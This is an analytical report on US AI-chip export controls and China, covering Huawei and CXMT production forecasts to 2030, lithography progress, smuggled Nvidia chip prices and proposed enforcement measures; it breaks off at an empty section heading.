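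Their evidence is weaker for advanced chips. They report that Chinese toolmakers' share of the domestic equipment market rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, beating a national target of 30%. But Allen describes the target as covering equipment for 20 to 14 nanometres, and they acknowledge that the gains probably come mostly from older processes. They also mention that China's chip output fell 9.8% in 2022, but the controls began in October of that year, too late to explain most of the fall.

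Public funding does not settle the question either. Shivakumar and colleagues give a total of $150 billion so far, while The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* gives well over $150 billion for 2014 to 2030. That is closer to three times the $52.7 billion the US CHIPS Act authorised than to the equivalent of a CHIPS Act virtually every year since 2014, as *Export Controls Backfire* describes it. A total for 2014 to 2030 cannot show whether spending sped up after 2022.

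Allen provides a better test with the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, which grew very quickly from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. Those figures do not fit a simple story in which the controls set off a boom, though they leave out Huawei's own equipment companies. Allen thinks early controls may have increased the desire for Chinese tools without cutting off foreign help, and that the 2022 and 2023 controls then made foreign experts and parts much harder to obtain.

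He also points out that China came to dominate solar cells without American controls, and that Tesla helped build up the Chinese suppliers who now serve its rivals. Selling to China can therefore strengthen its industry too. His comparison with nuclear submarines, which he argues China would keep developing even if America sold it as many as it wanted, is less convincing. A navy has reason to insist on a domestic supplier at almost any cost, but Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia until they feared losing access.

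### How advance notice led to stockpiling

The US government has said since 2022 that it would update its controls every year, so Chinese companies buy early. The clearest case is Samsung's rush of memory shipments in December 2024. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools that year because it expected a US blacklisting that never came.

Equipment sales figures show the same behaviour. According to Allen, the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. By July 2024, the heads of ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, expected Chinese purchases to slow because factories were struggling to absorb the equipment they had already bought.

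Stockpiling makes a new control look ineffective at first. Huawei could draw on stockpiled memory in 2025, so its output that year is weak evidence of what it can make under the controls. Stockpiling can also distort market shares later. If Chinese toolmakers sell $20 billion of equipment and foreign ones sell $60 billion, the domestic share is 25%. If foreign sales then fall to $37 billion because factories are using up their stockpiles, the domestic share rises to 35% even though Chinese sales haven't changed.

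### What a sound comparison would need

An estimate of what would have happened without the controls has to specify which ones to remove. If only the memory controls had been absent, Huawei would probably have made many more chips in 2026. If the chip ban had been absent too, Huawei might have had the parts but lost some of its customers to Nvidia. An estimate that removes the equipment controls would also have to allow for better factories.

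The starting date also affects the estimate. Companies such as YMTC were already reacting to the ZTE case by 2019, so comparing the years before and after 2022 treats some effects of American policy as part of the normal trend. The estimate also requires an assumption about how much Beijing would have spent without the controls. It needs a time horizon as well, because controls could reduce output until 2028 and raise it afterwards if the shortage pushes Chinese companies to master tools they would otherwise have imported.

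Market share and revenue cannot decide between the two claims, because both predict that Chinese companies will sell more chips while Nvidia's access is restricted. The following observations would be more useful:

| What to watch | Would favour Huang's claim | Would favour his opponents' claim |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output after the stockpiled HBM runs out | It keeps rising with Chinese memory | It stalls, or rises only when foreign memory arrives |
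| SMIC's advanced capacity | It grows with Chinese tools, including lithography machines | It grows only with foreign tools and servicing |
| Toolmakers' research spending | Growth rises above its rate before 2018 | Growth stays at or below that rate |
| Buyers who can freely choose Nvidia | Most keep buying Ascends | Most go back to Nvidia |

The evidence on memory should come first, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Chinese progress in lithography will take longer to judge. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with parts from older ASML models, but a working laboratory machine is still far from one that can process thousands of wafers a month.

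## Forecasting Chinese chip production to 2030

Memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to remain the limit for the next two years. Its forecast therefore starts with the wafers that CXMT uses for HBM. In simplified form, the calculation is:

H100e a year = memory wafers × Huawei's share × usable memory per wafer ÷ memory per chip × speed per chip

Usable memory is the memory left after losses from faulty dies, failed stacks and failed packages. A memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so chips finished in 2028 use memory from wafers started between August 2027 and July 2028.

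### From memory wafers to finished chips

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's HBM production, which rise from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The calculation for 2028 then runs roughly as follows:

1. If production rises steadily within each year, CXMT starts 726,000 HBM wafers between August 2027 and July 2028. Multiplying the final rate by twelve would give 1.2 million.
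2. Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM and everything from the smaller producer XMC, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT. Together that equals 75% of CXMT's output.
3. At 517 gigabytes of usable memory per wafer, Huawei has about 280 million gigabytes.
4. Its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, needs 288 gigabytes, so the memory is enough for about 980,000 chips.
5. Each 960DT is about as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so the total is about 1 million H100e.

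The table applies the same steps to all three years. The usable memory figures for 2026 and 2028 come from working backwards through Epoch AI's results, and the 2027 figure is the midpoint of those two.

| Chips with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers behind the year's chips | 106,000 | 385,000 | 726,000 |
| Huawei's share, including XMC | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Usable memory per wafer (GB) | 256 | 387 | 517 |
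| Memory per chip (GB) | 96 | 288 | 288 |
| Chips | 240,000 | 414,000 | 980,000 |
| **H100e** | **121,000** | **418,000** | **About 1 million** |

In the forecast, usable memory per wafer doubles between 2026 and 2028. To achieve this without making denser memory dies, CXMT would have to raise its overall yield from about 25% to about 50%. That would be a large improvement in two years, though the yield would still be well below SK Hynix's 70%.

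Huawei's total output may not grow in 2027. Chips with foreign memory provide about 367,000 H100e of its 2026 output, and most of that depends on a stockpile that is running out. If Huawei makes 418,000 H100e of chips with Chinese HBM in 2027 and 750,000 units of the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory, its total would be about 800,000 H100e, less than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects for 2026.

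Nvidia's output rises much faster in the forecast, from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would be about 1% of Nvidia's that year. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

### The limit moves from memory to speed

Nvidia's lead in total output is its lead in usable HBM multiplied by its lead in calculation speed per gigabyte. Memory bandwidth matters more for generating text, and Nvidia's lead in it can be calculated the same way, using bandwidth per gigabyte instead of calculation speed per gigabyte.

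| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Calculation speed per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total calculation speed** | **About 200 times** | **About 100 times** |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71 times** | **32 times** |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT expands quickly from a very low base. But Nvidia is increasing the amount of computation its chips do per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will perform 38,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second with 256 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960DT will perform 4,000 trillion with 288 gigabytes. Additional memory will therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than it would today.

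Reports of the Rubin Ultra's memory range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and its speed could be one to two times that of the earlier Rubin. A one-terabyte version would reduce Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte, and Nvidia could make fewer of them from the same amount of memory.

Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from the equivalent of 0.3 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028. Its output rises from 1.4% to 3.2% of Nvidia's. Huawei does better on this measure because its chips have high bandwidth relative to their calculation speed. For a company that mainly wants to serve models to users, the 2028 chips could be worth nearly three times as much as their H100e total suggests.

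### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei originally planned to launch the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027, Converge Digest reported. On 17 September 2026, its rotating chairman, David Wang, announced two versions of the chip, with the 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT, which is the training version, is now due three quarters earlier than first planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

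| Chip | Launch | Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 8,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 28,000 | 384 | Not announced |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

The 960 and 980 figures come from HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-re csúszik a Huawei Ascend 960 AI-chipje* (2026), which mistakenly describes the new launch date as a delay. The 970 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* and may have changed since.

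Before the September announcement, Epoch AI forecast that Nvidia's lead in 4-bit speed per chip would reach 17.5 times in 2027, comparing Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's 950. Rubin's lead over the 960DT is about 8.8 times.

Launching the 960DT early adds much less to total output. The 960DT has twice the calculation speed of the 144-gigabyte 950DT but also twice the memory, so a given supply of HBM provides the same computing power with either chip. The 960DT also needs faster memory. Eight stacks at 1.2 terabytes a second each would provide its bandwidth. That is about the speed of HBM3E, which CXMT was only preparing to make in limited quantities this autumn. Huawei could meet its launch date with only a small batch of chips to sell. The Ascend 970 should help more, because it doubles calculation speed again without adding memory.

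The 960PR could raise output sooner. It has 12.5 gigabytes a second of bandwidth for each gigabyte of memory, the same ratio as the 950PR, which suggests that it uses similar memory, slower than HBM. If so, Huawei can keep making large numbers of chips without HBM, a possibility that Epoch AI's main forecast leaves out. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the chip's 4-bit speed is twice what Huawei had led people to expect. That is consistent with Huawei's figures for a cluster of 15,488 chips, which reaches 120 million trillion operations a second, or about 7,700 trillion per chip (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

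If Huawei makes 750,000 960PRs in 2028, as many as the 950PRs it planned for 2026, they would add about 0.8 to 1.5 million H100e. The higher figure applies if their 8-bit speed is half their 4-bit speed, as on the 950, and the lower if it is no higher than the 960DT's. Huawei's total would then be 1.8 to 2.5 million H100e, or about 2% of Nvidia's. These chips would be good at processing prompts but would have little bandwidth for generating answers.

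Huawei's Ascend 970 is meant to be four times as fast as the 950, and most of that increase must come from packaging. SMIC makes the 950 and 960 on its N+3 process and will probably make the 970 on N+4, which Epoch AI expects to fit only 20% more transistors into each square millimetre. Without a better design, the 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon as the 950 (4 ÷ 1.2), which means larger dies, more dies in each package, or both. Either change would lower yields.

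TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, can fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area. Epoch AI expects that gap to persist through 2030 and concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's. Huawei's 960PR may be an exception at 4-bit precision, where its peak performance is close to that of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. But the B200 has more than three times the bandwidth.

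### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of logic on top of another. The design splits a circuit that would normally spread across one die between two dies, and connects them directly through copper pads on their facing surfaces. Signals that would have crossed a long stretch of silicon can instead travel a short vertical distance. Stacking can also fit twice as many transistors above the same area without making them smaller.

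At a symposium in May 2026, the head of Huawei's semiconductor division, He Tingbo, set a target of matching the transistor density of 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026). Epoch AI points out that Huawei's stacked chip would still be less efficient, harder to make and more expensive than a true 1.4-nanometre chip.

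Yield is a major obstacle. If a factory bonds two whole wafers before cutting them up, it cannot select good dies to pair, so the chance that both layers work is the square of a single die's yield. The table applies the defect density implied by Epoch AI's example of a phone processor with a 70% yield to larger dies.

| Size of each die | One die works | Both dies work |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm², a phone processor | 70% | 49% |
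| 400 mm², the size in the Ascend 950 | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm², near the maximum | 12% | About 1.5% |

These figures exclude bonding failures. They may also understate SMIC's yields, since the 40% yield reported for the 910C's dies implies 58% for a 400-square-millimetre die and 34% for a bonded pair. The factory could avoid most of the waste by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but it would then have to place each die on a wafer very precisely.

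Huawei is starting with phone chips because they are small and draw perhaps 10 watts, compared with hundreds for an AI chip, which makes it easier to remove heat from the lower layer. Huawei says its first folded phone chip packs in 54% more transistors, uses 41% less power and runs at a 13% higher clock speed, but the power and clock figures come from different settings, so a user cannot get both improvements at once.

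Huawei gives a density of 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip, while Ahmad and Wagner give 113 million for the process used to make it. Huawei evidently counts differently, so its figures cannot be reliably compared with those for TSMC's processes. By Huawei's count, density reaches 238 million in 2026 and 292 million in 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031. Two full layers at the 2025 density would hold only 310 million, so reaching 400 million may require a third layer.

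The Ascend 990 will be the first AI chip in the series to use LogicFolding, in 2030, so the technique will have almost no effect on output before then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic two years earlier, in its Feynman chips, with much denser layers made on a 1.6-nanometre process. Huawei has a reasonable chance of getting the machines it needs to bond the layers, since US rules don't control most bonding tools. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

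### China's own lithography machines

A Chinese source of lithography machines would make SMIC and CXMT less vulnerable to new export controls. The most advanced machines China can produce use DUV light with a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion. They can print features for 28 nm chips in one exposure, but 7 nm-class chips would still need repeated patterning.

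A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun producing immersion DUV lithography machines, and SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first ones in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest': Analysts wrote off China's chipmaking ambitions* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to make them on a commercial scale around the mid-2030s. The first deliveries don't disprove that forecast, because they don't amount to commercial-scale production. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the next step as limited deployment, and *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the production target at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML.

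Even five Chinese machines could support about 21,000 7 nm-class wafers a month if they worked as well as ASML's, assuming each machine made 150,000 exposures a month and each wafer needed 35. That is around a third of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026. But the first Chinese machines will probably be slower and less precise, so SMIC may use them for older chips first and keep its ASML machines for Ascends.

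EUV machines are much further away. James reports that China's EUV prototype has made no chips. In October, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made, but the source produces only 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. The start-up's source is three to five years from mass production, which would be 2029 to 2031. A factory would also need mirrors, masks and a machine that holds everything steady. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reaches a similar judgement. SMIC will therefore almost certainly have to keep using DUV for Ascend chips through 2030.

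### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also makes a rough estimate for 2030 on favourable assumptions. It assumes that China's memory makers will process 2 million wafers a month by the end of that year, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

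That estimate assumes the Ascend 980 performs 16,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but Huawei now promises 28,000 trillion. If the chip's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, the same memory would support 21 to 31 million H100e. If it is a third, as on Nvidia's B300, the range would be 14 to 21 million.

The supply of logic dies could prevent Huawei from reaching any of these figures. A wafer of the 950's dies provides about 21 H100e at the yields assumed earlier. After adjusting for 20% denser transistors and for failed packages, the figure is about 20. Huawei would therefore need 50,000 to 75,000 logic wafers a month, for AI chips alone, to make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. Nikkei Asia's sources describe 100,000 advanced wafers a month as a target. If SMIC reached it and Huawei's AI chips got 37.5% of the wafers, the share Grunewald assumes for 2026, those 37,500 wafers a month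 would be enough for about 9 million H100e a year. To make more, Huawei would need a larger share, output from its own factories or a design that gets more speed from the same silicon.

### What optimists and past forecasts suggest

The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic about memory. Its *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind in HBM and expects it to have a chance to catch up in 2028. It has CXMT shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026 and planning HBM4 for 2027. This may be right about the technology, but China could be only one generation behind and still produce too little HBM, and CXMT was still at the sampling stage with HBM3E in October.

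Huawei now speaks less confidently about supply. In August 2025, a Huawei executive said Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the US curbs on computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Shilov reports that by September 2026, Huawei had shelved a worldwide launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeded supply. Huawei's launch dates have been more reliable than its claims about self-sufficiency.

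But forecasters have also underestimated Huawei. The current estimate of its 2026 output is five times what Patel and colleagues forecast, mainly because of leftover foreign memory and the 950PR. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 could be too low for similar reasons, since it counts only Chinese HBM. If Huawei's output is again five times the forecast, it would make about 5 million H100e in 2028, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

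### How wrong the inputs would have to be

The table changes one input at a time in the forecast of 1 million H100e for 2028.

| Input | In the forecast | Changed to | Output, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers | 726,000 | 1,452,000 | 2.0 million |
| HBM yield | About 50% | 70%, as at SK Hynix | 1.4 million |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 65% | 100% | 1.5 million |
| Delay from wafer to chip | Five months | None | 1.3 million |
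| Memory per chip of the same speed | 288 GB | 144 GB | 2.0 million |

Even with all five changes, Huawei would make only about 10 million H100e, a tenth of Nvidia's output, and it would probably run out of logic dies before reaching that total. The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis forecast of 80,000 advanced wafers a month at SMIC by 2027. On Grunewald's assumptions, Huawei's AI chips would get 30,000 of these, enough for about 6 million H100e a year. The basic forecast needs only 5,000 wafers a month, so SMIC's capacity could be far lower than expected without reducing the output in that forecast.

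Smuggling more memory would face the same limit. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it could make about 11 million H100e. That output would require about 55,000 logic wafers a month.

Huawei would match Nvidia in 2028 only if the forecast were wrong by a factor of about 100, with large errors in both memory and logic. Even if Nvidia made no more in 2028 than in 2026, Huawei's 1 million H100e would be only about 4% of Nvidia's output.

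### Meeting China's own needs

China does not have to match Nvidia's output to supply its own companies, because Nvidia sells to the whole world. According to official figures, computing power inside China grew by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, or 1.35 million at an annual rate. That growth includes imported and smuggled chips.

Chinese designers could make more than that in 2028, a total of 2.3 to 3 million H100e. Huawei would make 1.8 to 2.5 million of these, including the 960PR. Its rivals would get the other 35% of CXMT's HBM, which could be enough for about 0.5 million more if their chips use memory as efficiently as Huawei's.

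Chinese chips could meet all demand for new computing power in 2028 if that demand grows by no more than 30% to 50% a year from its 2026 level. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales have since 2024, companies would want to add about 8.4 million H100e in 2028, and Chinese chips would cover only about a third. Both calculations assume that the computing power added in 2026 met demand in full, although buyers were already waiting more than a year for Huawei's newest chips.

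Small forecasting errors could therefore change the conclusion about whether China can supply itself, even if they don't affect the comparison with Nvidia. If CXMT used twice as many wafers for HBM as expected, total Chinese output in 2028 would rise by about 1.5 million H100e. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but China could meet its own demand if that demand grew by 70% to 80% a year.

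## Judging whether smuggling will still pay

In late November 2026, traders in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States (Shalev 2026, *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*, drawing on the *Washington Post*). At those prices, Huawei's Ascend 950DT would be a better buy for almost any purpose, but Huawei cannot make enough. This shortage currently does more to keep smuggling profitable than the price or quality of Chinese chips.

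### The break-even price of a smuggled chip

Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT, which has no authoritative public price. Smuggled chips have often resold for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, which would be $60,000 to $80,000 for a B300. The table also includes newer prices of $400,000 for a smuggled B300, about an eighth of what a server cost in November, and $32,000 for a 950DT, which allows for this year's reported 60% price rise.

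| Chip and price | 4-bit speed per dollar (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| B300, $40,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Smuggled B300, $60,000–80,000 | 0.17–0.23 | 0.10–0.13 |
| Smuggled B300, $400,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Ascend 950DT, $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT, $32,000 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

At the older markup, a smuggled B300 gives about twice as much calculation per dollar as a $20,000 Ascend, while the Ascend gives 1.5 to 2 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar. Training depends more on calculation speed, and inference (writing answers) depends more on bandwidth, so the incentive to smuggle should fade sooner for inference than for training. CNAS found in 2025 that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had used Chinese chips for training.

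To find the most a buyer should pay for a smuggled B300, multiply the Ascend's price by the B300's advantage in whatever limits the buyer's work. With the Ascend at $20,000, the break-even prices are:

- 4-bit calculation: 6.75 × $20,000 = $135,000
- 8-bit calculation: 4.5 × $20,000 = $90,000
- Memory bandwidth: 2 × $20,000 = $40,000

A company that mainly needs bandwidth should pay no markup, while one that trains at 8 bits could pay more than twice Nvidia's price. If the Ascend costs $32,000, the break-even prices rise to $216,000, $144,000 and $64,000.

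Electricity costs change these figures very little. If an Ascend draws 600 watts, a B300 draws 1,400, and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the 4.5 Ascends that match one B300 at 8 bits would use about $3,600 more electricity over four years. That raises the $90,000 break-even price by 4%. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports Jensen Huang's argument that China has enough green energy to make do with larger numbers of less efficient chips. He is probably right about the cost of power, but Huawei would still have to make the extra chips.

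Software matters more, because if Ascends deliver a fifth less of their peak speed than Nvidia's chips do, the break-even price rises from $90,000 to about $112,000. The lack of vendor support lowers that price. 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia has said it will provide no service or technical support for diverted B300 systems. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent Chinese shops that salvage parts from banned chips, so owners have some alternative. If failures still shortened a smuggled chip's useful life by a fifth, they would cancel out the software advantage. Failures are worse for training, where one faulty chip can interrupt a job running on thousands of others.

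### How the resale price rose

Smuggled chips used to be cheaper. In 2024 Nvidia's high-end chips cost less to use in Chinese data centres than in American ones, according to a *Financial Times* report described in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. By the summer of 2025, traders were charging about 50% more than the American price and making over $100,000 on each eight-chip server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

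Semafor attributes the next price jump, in April 2026, to a smuggling crackdown that dried up supply. Prices kept climbing through the autumn, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

| Date | Server | Price in China | Multiple of US price | Source |
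|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Eight B200s | $420,000–490,000 | 1.5 | Tom's Hardware |
| April 2026 | B300 | Nearly $1 million | About 2.5 | Semafor |
| June 2026 | B300 | $1.1 million | 2.8 | 凤凰网 |
| September 2026 | B300 | $2 million | 3.3–4 | Shalev |
| 9 November 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | 4.7–5.6 | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | Up to $3.4 million | 5–6 | Ferreira |

The multiples for April and June use an American price of $400,000, and those for September and 9 November use $500,000 to $600,000. Most of the rise came before BIS announced its rule on rented chips on 16 November, so the rule cannot be the main cause. Downing reports that Nvidia had already tightened the rental market by giving its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business.

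### Why buyers pay more than the break-even price

The break-even calculation assumes that the buyer can get an Ascend instead of a smuggled chip. Huawei admits that it cannot meet Chinese demand, and its customers may wait more than a year for the newest chips. Semafor reports that some of China's largest technology companies are rushing to buy Huawei chips. A company that cannot get Ascends must choose between a smuggled chip and no chip for a year, so it may pay far more than $135,000.

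Buyers have also bid up much older hardware. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 and that buyers were repurposing gaming cards. If an A100 server holds eight chips, that is about $32,000 per H100e, compared with about $60,000 for a B300 server at June's price. Buyers would therefore take almost any chip, but they paid nearly twice as much for the same calculation speed from new ones.

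November's prices are hard to justify even in a shortage. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) puts the American rent for a B300 at $7.19 an hour, so a server with eight of them would earn about $504,000 a year if rented out constantly. Before electricity and other costs, that would cover the server's American price in a little over a year, but covering $3.2 million would take more than six years. Either Chinese rents are several times higher than American ones or few customers are paying $3.2 million.

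Some evidence supports the second explanation. According to 方, resellers in Shenzhen say B300 servers are out of stock and that customers who want something immediately have to take H200s, H100s or A100s. *Washington Post* reporters did find vendors offering B300s, but some may have been quoting prices for servers they would still have to find. Anyone estimating the size of the trade should therefore treat $3 million as an asking price, and shouldn't multiply it by an assumed number of servers.

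### How the channels replace one another

A legal H200 competes directly with a smuggled B300. At an assumed price of $30,000, the H200 gives 66 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar, compared with 56 to 75 billion for a B300 at $60,000 to $80,000. The H200 also gives more bandwidth per dollar and carries no legal risk. At November's price of about $400,000, the B300 gives only 11 billion operations per second per dollar. If H200s were delivered in large numbers, buyers would have few reasons to choose a smuggled B300, except for training runs that need the fastest chips in one place.

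Beijing has held back most of the H200s that Washington approved. In early 2026, after China stopped H200s at the border, some companies considered buying them on the black market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Reuters' sources say 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. If they are right, Beijing could release more computing power than smugglers brought in during 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s under licence, so once that stock is gone, buyers would again have to turn to Ascends or smugglers.

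Nvidia has also told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the *Financial Times* reported (*Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, The Straits Times, 2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The halt makes it harder to divert chips to China, because smugglers have often bought them in South-East Asia, but it does not affect servers already there.

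The rental rule has made some of those servers easier to buy. In *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, Stan (2026) reports that sellers are offering thousands of B300s intended for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia are also looking for American customers, and rents there have dipped. According to 方, B300 rents in the United States fell by 7% between October and late November, while those in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November. Smugglers can therefore buy servers from owners who have lost their Chinese customers and sell them to Chinese companies that have lost access to rented ones.

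The number of diverted chips could become large after the rule's grace period ends in February 2027. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly 1 million H100e. If a tenth of that ended up in China, smugglers would have brought in another 100,000 H100e, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Most operators are more likely to find other customers, especially if they are large American companies, which would lose far more from a criminal case than they could gain.

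### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts that smuggling would grow have been accurate so far. By late 2023, the think tank CNAS already expected larger smuggling operations, according to Epoch AI. In June 2025, CNAS expected smuggled chips to make up a much larger share of the computing power China acquired, because of the H20 ban and the investigation into TSMC's production for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled to 480,000 H100e in 2025, not far below Huawei's output of roughly 550,000.

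The price rises of 2026 are consistent with Epoch AI's suggestion that enforcement might reduce smuggling. But prices would also have risen if demand had grown while smugglers brought in the same number of chips, so the rises alone don't show that smuggling fell.

Huawei lacks the memory to use most of the logic dies in Grunewald's separate estimate for 2026, so its customers have stayed in the market for Nvidia's chips. With enough memory, those dies would provide nearly seven times as much computing power as smugglers brought in during 2025, so forecasts based on China's supply of dies could easily have suggested that smuggling would soon end.

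### Making smuggling riskier

Seizing servers does little to deter smugglers when prices are this high. A smuggler who buys servers for $550,000 each and resells them for 1.5 times as much recovers the purchase price if two-thirds of them arrive. If they resell for twice the purchase price, half have to arrive, and at $3.2 million each, only about 17% do. These figures exclude the costs of freight and middlemen. Seizures can also raise the resale price of the servers that do arrive, because they reduce supply.

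Prison is a stronger deterrent than a financial loss, which a smuggler can recover by charging more for the next shipment. The guilty plea in the Supermicro case and the charges against the company's co-founder are likely to matter more than the value of the servers, particularly to employees of American companies. Traders inside China face less risk of prison because reselling the chips is legal there.

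Chinese customs officers can still stop the goods. James links June's price rises to a customs freeze as well as the smuggling crackdown. Beijing aims to promote Chinese chips rather than enforce American rules, so its officials may become less strict if shortages start to hurt Chinese AI companies.

CNAS proposed several ways to improve American enforcement. The most technical is location verification, in which a chip proves that it is outside China:

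1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away.

Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, so a chip that answered a server in Singapore quickly enough could not be in mainland China. CNAS suggests that BIS make regular checks like this a condition of export licences. Dummy servers, which the Supermicro defendants allegedly used to fool inspectors, would fail the checks because they lack the chips' keys. The main weakness is that a missing reply shows only that a chip has disappeared or gone offline, not where it is. Location checks could give Beijing another reason to reject legal chips, since it has already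 alleged that the H20 has back doors.

CNAS also wants exporters and owners to notify BIS whenever controlled chips change hands. Such a register would be useful now that thousands of B300s are up for resale in Asia. C4ADS recommends checking end users after the sale and working more closely with governments in the region. Nvidia already inspects some large orders. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff, according to a press account that Epoch AI quotes. Inspections that depend on an order's size give smugglers a reason to split their purchases.

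Whistleblowers could expose smaller deals. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in April 2025 to reward people who report export violations. CNAS compares the idea to the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalty. CNAS thinks several of the smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. At the same rates, an informant could have received at least $20 million, which may be more than many employees could earn from taking part in the smuggling.

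All of these measures need investigators. CNAS urged Congress to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year. It put BIS's export enforcement budget at $55 million, less than half of the $140 million that smugglers probably made from three reported cases. The gross profit on about 21 B300 servers at November's asking prices would equal that budget. Shalev reports that the Commerce Department has moved export-control agents onto the security detail of its secretary, Howard Lutnick.

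### From finished chips to memory and equipment

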